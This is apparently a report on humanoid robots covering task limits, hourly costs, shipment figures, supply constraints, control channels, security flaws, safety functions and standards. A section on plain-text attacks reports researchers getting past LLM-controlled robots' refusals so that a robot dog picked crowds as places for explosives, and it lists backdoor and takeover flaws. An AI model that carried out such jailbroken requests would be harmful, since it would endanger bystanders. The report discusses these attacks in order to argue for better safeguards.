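The robots also mostly handle objects whose shapes are known in advance. A tote has a standard shape and handles, and a warehouse shelf has a standard base for a robot to lift. Where objects vary, as they do for Robin and Vulcan, companies narrow the job by adding special tools and sending awkward items to people.

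Small errors usually don't matter. A tote can land a couple of centimetres off centre and still travel down the conveyor. When something does go wrong, recovery is easy because the parcel is still on the belt, or the product is still in the gripper, and the robot can try again.

Driverless taxis don't fit this pattern very well. Streets vary, and a mistake can kill someone. Driving has some advantages, since a car is supposed to avoid contact with everything around it, roads have rules and maps, and stopping is usually a safe response. But Waymo still needed many years of testing to make its taxis reliable. A company can make up for a missing advantage with that much work if the market is large enough to pay for it.

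Repair lacks most of these advantages. A technician first has to diagnose the fault, often by taking apart a machine that someone else has modified, and a stripped screw can make the next step harder. Cabling involves soft objects in hidden spaces. Amazon's researchers found that soft items don't transmit force consistently, so the stowing robot got poor information from touch. A cable behind a wall would presumably cause the same problem, and cameras couldn't see it.

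Care work puts the robot in contact with a person who may be frail or frightened and may move suddenly. The robot can't undo a fall by trying again, and factories still keep humanoids behind barriers. Construction sites change every day, and later work can cover a mistake before anyone finds it. Plumbers and electricians also work in the same spaces, often in an order that changes when a delivery is late.

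Robots can take over parts of nursing and construction jobs. Carrying linen through a hospital is much like moving a warehouse cart, and bringing plasterboard to the right floor is easier than fitting it around a pipe. This would save labour without removing the need for a nurse or builder. A claim such as "robots now work in construction" is therefore not very informative unless the task is specified.

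### What would show the boundary moving

The share of all assigned jobs that robots finish without help would be more informative than their success rate per attempt. Vulcan Pick's 90.9% rate could rise just because the robot skipped more hard requests. Companies should also publish how many jobs they filtered out beforehand. An increase in both the range of jobs and the share completed would be real progress.

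Human minutes per hundred jobs would be harder to manipulate than accuracy. The total should include the time of remote operators, on-site supervisors and people who pick up dropped items. A robot with its own full-time supervisor uses 60 minutes of human time for every hour it works, even if the supervisor rarely intervenes. Moving from one supervisor per robot to one for every 20 would show that customers trusted the machines, and would matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

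A third measure is the time needed to set up a different job. Agibot's figure of one to two weeks is for copying a workstation it had already worked out. If a robot could learn an unrelated task in a day, repetition would matter much less, and small or occasional jobs would become worth automating. That would challenge Lee's forecast more directly than deploying another 10,000 humanoids to carry totes. General language models could help because they can work without demonstrations of each task, but the best one succeeded in only 41% of XDOF's trials. It would have to cut its failure rate about 60-fold to reach 99% success.

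Customers' behaviour can show whether the published numbers are meaningful. Good signs would be repeat orders, contracts that continue after the maker stops publicising them, and humanoids working beside people without a barrier. A rise in the share of humanoids bought for factories and warehouses would also be a good sign, provided the robots stayed in use.

The hardest jobs need tests that aren't tailored to the robot. For repair, a company could send a robot to every call-out a technician received in a month, including the impossible ones, and count how many it finished without help and how many machines it made worse.

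## What a robot costs per hour and how fast fleets can grow

A reliable robot will spread only if an hour of its work is worth more to the buyer than it costs. Buyers of factory arms and warehouse carts mostly compare that cost with wages. Many buyers of humanoids have bought them for other reasons, so it is hard to tell from today's sales how many humanoids employers will eventually want.

### Why firms buy robots

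The obvious reason to use robots is to save on wages. The German company Schaeffler pays $20 an hour for an entry-level job at its car-parts factory in South Carolina, where the robot Digit carries baskets. A robot that cost $15 an hour and worked as fast as a person would save $20,000 over 4,000 hours.

Some employers can't find workers at the wage they offer. For them, a robot can be worth buying even if it costs more per hour than a worker would, because the alternative is an idle production line. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the German consultancy Roland Berger, projects that between 2025 and 2050 the working-age population will fall by 24% in China and 18% in the European Union, while growing by 4% in the United States. About 45% of German manufacturers already lack qualified people for their vacancies.

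Night work is especially hard to staff, and Roland Berger suggests leaving nights and weekends to machines. Running a robot for longer hours also lowers its purchase cost per hour. A $100,000 robot that becomes obsolete after three years costs $16.67 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year and half that if it works 4,000.

Robots can also take over work that injures people. Someone who carried one of Digit's 25-pound baskets every minute would lift more than five tonnes in an eight-hour shift. An employer that automates this job may save on sick pay, insurance and staff turnover, but comparisons of hourly rates rarely include these savings.

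Governments have their own reasons for wanting robots. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The Chinese state also buys humanoids for centres that record training data. *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), an IT之家 report on figures from the research firm IDC, describes these centres as an important source of orders.

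Many private buyers also want humanoids for training data. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions and companies had bought them to generate data (Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026)). Roland Berger finds that factories that try humanoids on simple carrying jobs often do so as the maker's development partners, since wheeled carts can already do much of that work. It advises makers to run pilots of 10 to 50 robots and to value varied data above productivity.

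Sales of this kind can grow quickly while robots are still slow and expensive. They could also level off quickly, once laboratories have enough robots or developers find cheaper data. Figure's results with recordings of human behaviour suggest that developers may be able to collect some of the data without robots.

### The cost of an hour's work

The hourly cost of a robot has four main parts:

cost per hour = P ÷ H + (m × P) ÷ h + w ÷ n + e

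P is the purchase price and H is the number of hours the robot works before it wears out. Each year, maintenance costs a share m of the price, spread over h working hours. A supervisor who costs w an hour looks after n robots, and e is the cost of electricity. The illustrative numbers below are for a robot that works 4,000 hours a year for three years.

| Cost | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
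| Purchase | $100,000 ÷ 12,000 hours | $8.33 |
| Maintenance | 15% of $100,000 ÷ 4,000 hours | $3.75 |
| Supervision | $40 ÷ 10 robots | $4.00 |
| Power | 1 kilowatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.15 |
| Total | | $16.23 |

A robot working at half human speed, roughly the pace of UBTech's Walker S2, takes two hours to do one hour of a person's work, so its cost per human-equivalent hour is about $32. It would have to reach 81% of human speed to match a $20 wage. Speed matters less where a machine sets the pace, since a robot that feeds a slow press only has to keep up with the press.

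Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Cost per hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 | $32 |
| The robot works at human speed | $16 | $16 |
| The robot costs $30,000 | $8 | $16 |
| The robot lasts one year | $33 | $66 |
| Each robot has its own supervisor | $52 | $104 |

Supervision has the largest effect on a robot's hourly cost. If each robot needs a full-time supervisor, even a free robot that never broke down would cost more than $40 an hour. Cheaper hardware therefore helps much less than it seems to until one person can supervise many robots.

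The calculation leaves out installation, insurance, interest and floor space. If setting up a workstation cost $50,000 and served one robot for its whole life, it would add $4.17 an hour. Copies of the same workstation would cost much less.

Agility puts the cost of Digit at $10 to $25 an hour, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, so the illustrative $16 falls within its range. A worker paid $20 an hour costs perhaps $26 with benefits and payroll taxes, which makes Digit look roughly competitive. If Digit works at half human speed, though, it would cost $20 to $50 to do what a person does in an hour. The comparison also depends heavily on whether Agility's range includes the contractor who watches the robots, and Agility has not disclosed Digit's price. Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of Digits in its American and European plants by 2030, which suggests that it finds the arrangement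 promising.

Roland Berger projects a much lower cost of about $2 an hour, for robots priced at $20,000 to $30,000. With the maintenance, power and working hours assumed above, a $25,000 robot would reach $2 only if it lasted about 27,000 hours, or nearly seven years, and needed no supervision. An arm can last that long, since one Sawyer ran for 35,236 hours. But Roland Berger also says advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use, so the $2 figure is best read as describing a mature product that nobody has built yet.

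### Renting instead of buying

A customer who buys a robot bears the loss if it breaks down or a better model comes out. Under robots as a service, the customer pays by the hour, the month or the task, and the provider owns the machine, repairs it and updates it. A provider with the costs in the first table would need about $65,000 a year per robot to break even. It would charge more to cover the risk that the robot wears out early or the customer sends it back.

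Renting suits a technology that is changing quickly. A warehouse can try ten robots without spending $1 million to buy them, and the provider has a strong reason to make them last. But customers can leave easily, so a rented fleet could shrink as fast as it grew.

GXO, which runs the Spanx warehouse where Digit moves totes, has made an agreement of this kind with Apptronik, the American maker of a humanoid called Apollo. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes trials from 2027 in picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, the companies intend to introduce up to 1,000 of them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. Even 1,000 is small compared with worldwide shipments, which reached about that many humanoids every six days in the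 third quarter of 2026.

In China, robot rental has grown around entertainment. Counterpoint Research (2026) finds that companies that rent out robots for performances widely use Agibot's small X2. A rental company may hire out the same robot to a shopping centre one day and a wedding the next. These rentals bring in income, but they are little evidence that a factory would pay for the robot every day.

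### How many humanoids makers have shipped

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) gives Agibot 28.8% of the quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1% and UBTech 19.8%. In August, Counterpoint had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 total. Makers need to ship only about 12,000 more in the last quarter to reach 50,000.

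Other organisations count differently, and their totals for the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Total | Agibot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 5,300 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,400 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | | | |
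| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | Over 40,000, Chinese makers only | | | |

The first row comes from a Bloomberg report carried by GDN Online (2026). The Alliance's claim comes from ChinaTechNews (2026), and Zhang's comes from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The IDC row draws on *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, by the technology journalist Koetsier (2026), and on Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), which gives the same Agibot total.

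IDC counts fewer robots than Counterpoint from the two biggest makers but more in total, because it finds about twice as many from the rest of the market. Small makers are harder to track, and some of their products are borderline cases. IDC's definition covers human-like and semi-human machines, typically with a torso, a head and two arms (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). IDC also noted that small, cheap humanoids had begun to reach Chinese consumers through online shops, and a firm that treats these as toys will get a lower total.

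Some definitions of a humanoid include robots with wheels instead of legs. Counterpoint's account of Agibot's humanoids includes the G series, and the G2, which works on the tablet lines at Longcheer, has wheels. The International Federation of Robotics also accepts wheeled robots, but it leaves out consumer and military robots and requires humanoids to operate autonomously. It counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025.

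Estimates for 2025 also depend on the stage at which robots are counted. Omdia put shipments that year at about 13,000, according to Gizmochina (2026), while IDC estimated 18,000 shipments and more than 35,000 orders to date. The research firm Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 robots produced. Robots that makers keep for testing or data collection count as produced but not as sold. Robots on order may take a year to be delivered, or may never be. The high Chinese totals for 2026 may include more robots that were kept by their makers or ordered but not delivered, but neither body's figure is easy to reconcile with the others.

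By IDC's count, Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) says that China "shipped" 77.9%, which could be mistaken for its share of manufacturing. If Chinese customers bought only Chinese robots, about 4,300 of the 23,750 that Chinese companies made went abroad.

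Totals also count robots of different sizes together. Of about 5,200 humanoids that Agibot shipped in 2025, only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Roland Berger describes the smaller class as 120 to 140 cm tall and suited to simple tasks. A fleet of these smaller robots could lift less than the same number of Digits.

The mix of sizes also makes prices hard to interpret. Koetsier reports that the average price of a humanoid fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later. But IDC's full-year totals for 2025, $440 million for 18,000 robots, give an average of about $24,000. On those figures, the average price fell sharply in late 2025 and then rose again. Sales of small models probably explain much of this, so the one-fifth drop Koetsier reports doesn't show that any particular robot has become that much cheaper to make. The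 price of one model over several years would be better evidence.

Few of these robots work in factories. Interact Analysis estimates that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went to real-world uses, mostly small trials, and that long-term installations with a clear business case were largely absent (Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026)). A McKinsey consultant estimated that only about 200 were working in factories. By comparison, factories installed 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. The 38,000 humanoids are mainly a sign of how quickly manufacturers can expand.

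### Announced capacity and delivered robots

A company can announce a factory years before it has customers, or even a finished design. Figure said in 2025 that its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Roland Berger estimates that all of North America made about 500 that year, and China about 15,000. In January 2026, Tesla announced a long-term goal of making a million Optimus robots a year at its factory in Fremont, California.

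By July, Tesla was setting up two production lines, and Elon Musk had called increasing their output the hardest task of its kind ever, according to headlines collected in 第一财经's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). The first robots were to go to an "Optimus Academy" to collect training data, so early output will show that Tesla can make robots but won't measure customer demand.

UBTech shows that real growth can be fast. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and, in the same period, raised its 2026 target for Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Its share of Counterpoint's third-quarter total implies about 3,200 robots of all types, roughly six times its quarterly average for the first half. Agibot shipped about 4,600 in the third quarter, slightly below its own first-half quarterly average. One maker's growth can therefore be a misleading guide to the whole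 market, which grew by about 45% over the same period.

Assembly is probably the easier part of expansion. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory in China could take less than a year to build, but parts suppliers also have to expand.

### Parts and repair staff

Advanced hands that wear out within a year are costly to replace. If a pair cost $8,000 and lasted 3,000 hours, it would add $2.67 to every hour of work, more than the consultancy's projected hourly cost of the whole robot. Each robot would also need several pairs over a three-year life, so production of hands would have to grow faster than production of robots. In many jobs, robots could avoid the problem by using simple two-fingered grippers.

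Every powered joint needs its own actuator, usually a motor with gears. Roland Berger counts 25 to 35 actuators in a typical humanoid. At 30 each, building 50,000 humanoids a year would take 1.5 million actuators. If an ordinary industrial robot has six joints, the 542,000 installed in 2024 needed about 3.3 million. Humanoids would therefore need more actuators than industrial robots once production passed about 110,000 a year, although many of their joints are smaller.

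Harmonic drives, which are precise, compact gears, already have long delivery times, as do powerful motors. Most of the second-tier suppliers that Roland Berger examined were still testing their parts and needed at least one to two more years to reach mass production. They hesitate to build capacity because robot designs keep changing, and a new factory could end up making parts that the next robots don't use. Roland Berger doesn't expect the hardware to settle until about 2028 or 2029. Large, binding orders would reduce the suppliers' risk, but robot makers can't easily place them before they have customers.

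Political limits on magnet supply affect robot makers before physical limits do. The strongest compact motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. In April 2025, Musk said Chinese export limits had affected production of Optimus. If each humanoid contains 3 kg of these magnets, building 50,000 humanoids a year would take 150 tonnes, a tiny share of world production, which is in the low hundreds of thousands of tonnes. Building 51 million a year would take about 153,000 tonnes, enough to require many new mines and processing plants.

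American rules could also raise costs. Roland Berger expects restrictions to exclude Chinese suppliers of 13 critical components and estimates that export controls and similar measures make such parts two to three times as expensive. This would slow American fleet growth much more than Chinese fleet growth, so the worldwide number of robots could keep rising while robots stayed scarce in some countries.

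Repair staff may become scarce later, since the number needed depends on how many robots are in use. If each robot needs two hours of a technician's time a month, one technician can look after about 67 robots. A fleet of 90 million would need 1.3 million technicians, well above the number of car mechanics in the United States. Remote diagnosis and parts that snap in and out would reduce the number of technicians needed. Robots that could repair each other would reduce it much further, but repair is one of the jobs robots do worst.

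For now, demand seems to limit fleet growth more than the supply of parts does, as Agibot's supply-chain chief suggested. If robots suddenly became much more useful, demand could exceed the supply of gears and hands within months, and prices might rise for a while even as makers expanded production.

### What yearly doubling would mean

Small differences in growth become enormous over a decade. Starting from 50,000 humanoids in 2026, annual production would develop like this:

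| Year | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 100,000 | 71,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 2036 | 51 million | 1.6 million |
| 2046 | | 51 million |

The last cell in the middle column would be 52 billion robots a year, more than six for every person alive, so yearly doubling has to slow at some point. Ordinary factories with human workers could in principle follow either path, without robots building robots, the mechanism behind an industrial explosion.

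The number of robots in use depends on both production and how long each robot lasts. If each lasts three years, the fast path gives about 90 million working robots in 2036 and the slow path about 3.5 million. The difference between these paths is close to what Lee and Cotra disagree about. The fast path nearly reaches Lee's threshold for mass use, 100 million robots, in the shortest time he allows. On the slow path, there would still be fewer robots than lorries.

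Fifty-one million robots a year would also need buyers. At $20,000 each, they would cost about $1 trillion, or two-fifths of what Roland Berger says the world spends on new vehicles each year. People buy cars on that scale because cars are useful every day, and humanoids that mostly dance, guide visitors and collect data could not attract nearly that much money.

Forecasts for 2030 mostly lie near the faster path:

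| Forecaster | Shipments in 2030 | Implied doubling time from 50,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 446,000 | 1.3 years |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 | 1.2 years |
| IDC | Over 750,000 | 1.0 year |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million | 0.9 years |

Morgan Stanley's forecast, reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), leaves out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers use themselves, so it is lower than a forecast of all production would be. Bank of America also expected 90,000 shipments in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, reaching that total would require 52,000 shipments in the last quarter, more than three times the number in the third. The forecast looks plausible against the two broader Chinese counts, which is another reason to compare a forecast only with data from a similar count.

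In April 2026, IDC (2026) expected 510,000 shipments in 2030. By September, five months of strong sales had raised that forecast by about half, to more than 750,000. The forecast therefore probably reflects recent growth more than any separate knowledge of 2030, and a bad year could lower it just as quickly.

Forecasts for 2035 differ even more. Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million shipments that year, while the component figures in Roland Berger's optimistic case imply about 30 million. From 2026, shipments would have to double about every 19 months to reach Omdia's figure and every year to reach Roland Berger's. Roland Berger says the timing of mass adoption is uncertain, and its readers include companies that might pay for advice on entering the market.

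Past growth supports neither side decisively. Counterpoint's total roughly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so yearly doubling would be a slowdown, but that growth started from about 5,500 robots. Annual installations of ordinary industrial robots took about ten years to double, according to the IFR, even though those robots have been useful for decades. Humanoids could follow either pattern, depending on whether they remain a research tool, become another specialised machine or learn enough jobs to sell as widely as cars.

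### Which data would tell the paths apart

The simplest way to tell whether shipments are doubling every year or every two years is to follow one firm's count. If they double every year, Counterpoint's third-quarter total will rise from 16,000 in 2026 to about 32,000 in 2027. If they double every two years, it will be nearer 23,000. Firms' current counts differ by more than that gap, so comparing one firm's 2026 figure with another's 2027 figure could suggest either rate. By late 2028 the totals under the two rates would differ by a factor of two, and a single consistent series should show which is right.

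Shipment totals alone could still mislead, because they don't distinguish a burst of state orders for data centres from a burst of warehouse orders. One check is Counterpoint's forecast, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027. Factories and warehouses took 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. If their share stays below a third through 2027 while total shipments double, entertainment and research will still account for most demand, and fast growth will be less likely to last.

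Hours of paid work would be more informative than the number of robots. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year is worth far more to its owner than one that performs at weekends. According to Gasgoo, Agibot's X2 robots work more than ten hours a day as shopping guides, which would be about 3,650 hours a year if they worked every day. Agibot put 100 robots in stores of the British supermarket Asda. If Asda renewed that arrangement after the novelty had worn off, the renewal would be more informative than the original order, and so would a decision by GXO to go beyond its first trials.

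Makers could also publish the cost of keeping a robot running for a year, including replacement hands and the technician's time. With the illustrative figures, a robot that works at human speed, with one supervisor for every 20 robots, would cost about $14 an hour, low enough to compete with many factory wages in rich countries. If running costs stay near $32 per human-equivalent hour, most employers will buy humanoids only where workers are scarce or the job is dangerous.

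Suppliers' investments should be the earliest sign of rapid growth. Doubling annual output from 200,000 to 400,000 humanoids would require six million more actuators a year, and gear makers would have to start building that capacity a year or two earlier. Binding orders for gears and motors would be stronger evidence than an announced assembly line, because a supplier loses money if the robots are never built.

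## Who can give robots orders, and what can stop them

A robot's buyer shares control of it with other parties. In one morning, a warehouse humanoid might take a spoken request from the worker beside it, a job from the warehouse's computers, a new motion policy from its maker and a plan from a language model in another company's data centre. Some of these parties can override others, and most can't see what the others have told the robot to do.

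### Six sources of commands

The person beside a robot has the most direct control over it. With an industrial arm, that person can press the emergency stop, choose an operating mode and move the arm slowly with a handheld control. Under ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, owners can lock the mode selector with a key or access code, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). This prevents a passer-by from switching the arm from slow manual movement to automatic work. If the robot takes spoken instructions, anyone within earshot may be able to give it a task. These actions don't change the robot's software or affect any other robot, and the person may not know that a remote operator is also giving it orders.

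Fleet software lets the owner command many robots at once. A manager can send a hundred of them to a loading bay, mark an aisle as closed or pause the whole fleet. The software usually doesn't let the manager retrain the motion policy or raise the maker's force limits. It also can't pause a robot that has lost its connection, so each robot needs to stop by itself when the connection drops.

The maker can change how a robot responds to everyone else's commands. On every connected robot of a given model, an update can replace the motion policy, change any limit stored in ordinary software or remove a feature. An update can't make a motor stronger, reach a robot that stays offline or disable a stop button wired directly into the motors' power supply. Safety limits therefore protect people from a bad update only if the maker has put those limits where updates can't change them.

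A cloud model provider influences the robot's goals for as long as the robot uses the provider's model. The provider receives the images and requests that the robot sends, and it can change how the model answers, refuse certain tasks or close the account. Perlo and colleagues worry that a household robot could feed its owner the model developer's propaganda. But the provider can use only the commands that the robot's interface offers, and a robot with its own walking policy would stay upright if the provider shut down the service.

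A government can order companies in its territory to use any of these channels. It might demand camera recordings, a secret update or a shutdown. Vermeer and colleagues are particularly concerned that Chinese firms could become the main suppliers of robots to the United States, which might let China spy and commit sabotage on a large scale. Other governments have some legal power over their own robot makers. They would still need a company's engineers to cooperate, and a harmful update sent to thousands of customers would be hard to keep secret.

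An intruder gains the same control as the stolen account or device, with the same limits. The access code for one robot arm gives control of only that arm, while the keys a maker uses to prove its updates are genuine could give control of every robot it has sold. Someone who broke into a fleet manager's account could send robots to the wrong place, but usually couldn't make them exceed the maker's speed limits.

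### Harmful instructions in plain text

An attacker may not need to break into a robot if its language model will carry out a harmful request. In an article republished by the Oxford Martin School, Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes how he and colleagues in the US used only text to get a range of AI-controlled robots to act dangerously. The systems readily refused openly violent commands, but the researchers found ways around those refusals. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

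The trial shows that the robot dog would choose targets, but not that it would carry out an attack, and Barez gives no success rates. Perlo and colleagues, who include Barez, cite several other studies that found the same weakness in commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants, with possible results including deliberate collisions with people. They also cite evidence that commercial robots revealed confidential information when asked simple questions.

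Refusals are an unreliable safeguard even when nobody tries to bypass them. In the RoboHarm tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused only a fifth of the harmful requests. Better training could raise that share, but a robot would still need some protection against the model's mistakes.

### Security flaws in robots already sold

Researchers have also found conventional security flaws in robots on the market. The US government cited three of them in July 2026 when it restricted foreign-made robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an alert from a law firm, summarises them:

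- An April 2025 report identified a possible pre-installed backdoor in four-legged robots, which gave remote access to their cameras and full control of their movements.
- In September 2025, a flaw that reportedly affected Unitree's robots let an attacker take over one robot and look for others nearby.
- In early 2026, a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, including live video, sound and detailed maps of people's homes.

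The home-robot flaw reached the most machines, but K&L Gates describes it mainly as a way to spy on people. The Unitree flaw is more worrying for physical safety because an attack using it could spread from robot to robot. Unitree shipped roughly 4,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, so a similar flaw in its current models could affect a large fleet. The US government raised the prospect of a "humanoid botnet", a network of hijacked robots, but K&L Gates doesn't report that anyone has created one. It also doesn't attribute any of the three cases to a foreign government.

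These cases show that remote takeover is a practical problem and that it doesn't require a very capable AI. The government chose them to justify restricting foreign robots, so they don't show whether American robots are any more secure.

### Stops, limits and protected zones

The main safeguard is a safety function, a protective mechanism designed to work regardless of what the AI commands. Barez wants zones around people that robot arms can't enter, and a physical brake that works when the AI fails. Neither should depend on a language model assessing the situation correctly.

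An emergency stop button usually opens two separate circuits. The safety controller compares them and stops the robot if they disagree, so a single broken wire stops the robot instead of disabling the button. Some stops cut power to the motors immediately, while others cut it only after bringing the robot to a controlled stop.

To enforce a speed limit, a safety processor reads the joint sensors separately from the main program and stops the robot if it moves too fast. Speed matters a lot because the energy of a moving part rises with its square:

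energy = ½ × mass × speed²

An arm whose moving part has an effective mass of 5 kg carries 10 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second but 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A force limit covers cases where the arm presses against someone instead of hitting them. The robot stops if the estimated external torque on its joints gets too high.

A protected zone can be a fence with a switch on the gate, a laser scanner that detects people's legs or a boundary that exists only in software. Perlo and colleagues mention control barrier functions, a mathematical tool for keeping a robot within such a boundary. A simple version limits how fast the robot's hand and a person may approach each other:

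r + p ≤ k × (d − s)

Here r is the hand's speed towards the person, p is the person's speed towards the hand, d is the distance between them and s is the smallest distance allowed. The constant k sets how sharply the robot must slow down. Suppose s is 0.3 metres and k is 2 per second. If the person is standing still 0.8 metres away, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.4 metres, the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second.

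If the person walks forward at 1.5 metres per second from 0.8 metres away, the rule gives r ≤ −0.5, so the hand must retreat at at least half a metre per second. The program replaces any command that breaks the rule with the nearest one that satisfies it, whether the command came from the owner, a language model or an intruder. But the rule depends on an accurate distance reading, and it fails if the hand has no room to retreat.

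Engineers traditionally designed robot safety functions to cope with accidental faults. They estimated how often a relay would stick, but didn't consider whether someone might deliberately change the speed limit. Safety functions on a connected robot have to withstand both faults and tampering, which is easiest when they run on separate hardware that the main computer can't modify.

### Why cutting power can topple a humanoid

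Cutting power to a robot arm that is bolted to the floor is usually safe. Electricity holds the arm's brakes open, so when the power goes, springs close them and the joints lock. A suction gripper may still drop its load.

A standing humanoid can't rely on its base in this way. If its joints go limp, it collapses. Even if they lock, it can topple like a falling ladder:

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t ÷ √(L/g))

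L is the height of the centre of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. The formula holds for small angles. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a one-degree lean grows to about 14 degrees in one second. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at that height has about 600 joules to lose in a fall, 60 times the energy of the fast-moving arm above. Limits on its motors can't reduce that energy, because it comes from gravity.

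A humanoid therefore needs a controlled stop, such as kneeling or sitting before the power goes off. That takes perhaps a couple of seconds, during which its sensors, battery and balance program must keep working. If the balance program caused the emergency, or an intruder has altered it, the robot has no safe way to stop. A separate backup controller would help, though it would add weight and cost. In Figure's Helix 02, a neural network handles balance, so a controlled stop that relied on that network would not be fully independent of the AI.

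Designers can avoid the risk of a fall by putting a humanoid's upper body on a wide, heavy base with wheels, as Agibot does with the robots that handle tablets at Longcheer, but these robots can't use stairs or cross rough ground. For humanoids without such a base, the usual solution is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

The current edition of ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, came out in February 2025. It was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) limits the document to industrial robots, excluding consumer products, medical and military robots, and service robots in places open to the public.

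Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots on industrial sites. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. Work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta, a parts supplier, is part of the group writing the new standard.

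In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under review, which is an early stage. The draft defines balancing robots as machines that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction a remote operator controls entirely. A planned second part will cover installing balancing robots for particular jobs. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the first part as a European standard.

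A humanoid in a home would come under ISO 13482 instead. A revised edition was in its final approval stage in June 2026, according to ISO, and includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people. Prather, who works at ASTM, another standards organisation, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards leave out balance, untrained users and the emotional influence a humanlike machine can have. Such standards are usually voluntary, but buyers and insurers often insist on them.

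### European and American law

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period. *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by the German testing company TÜV NORD, explains that machines placed on the market before that date only have to meet the old rules. The change therefore won't require owners to upgrade robots they already have.

The new requirements include protection against corruption, so accidental or deliberate tampering with software must not make a machine dangerous. This closes some of the gap between safety engineering and security. But according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, a technical standard meant to help makers comply was running late, and industry groups asked to postpone the requirement until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. They also asked for at least two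 more years before rules on assessing AI-based safety components apply.

The EU has also changed which law covers AI in machinery. The European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57 (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and the EU published them on 24 July. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission still has to write them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, Germany's commission on workplace safety and standards. The target date for applying them is 2 August 2028, so robot makers could spend about 18 months under the new Machinery Regulation without detailed AI requirements. Manufacturers should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to the French workplace-risk organisation EUROGIP.

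The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them in the country. On 28 July 2026, it announced that it would stop approving new foreign-made mobile robots, whatever the nationality of the maker (FCC, 2026). The security agencies behind the decision had warned that hostile actors could watch Americans through such robots or "remotely commandeer the robots".

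The restriction covers humanoids, robot dogs and many household machines, including robot vacuums and lawnmowers that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have the listed sensors, software and network connection. It excludes fixed arms and cars, and drones fall under a separate one. A maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the applicant must commit to moving production to the US. According to K&L Gates, a robot is also exempt if more than 65% of its value comes from American-made components.

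| Rule | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Current since February 2025 | Homes, public places and the risks of moving around |
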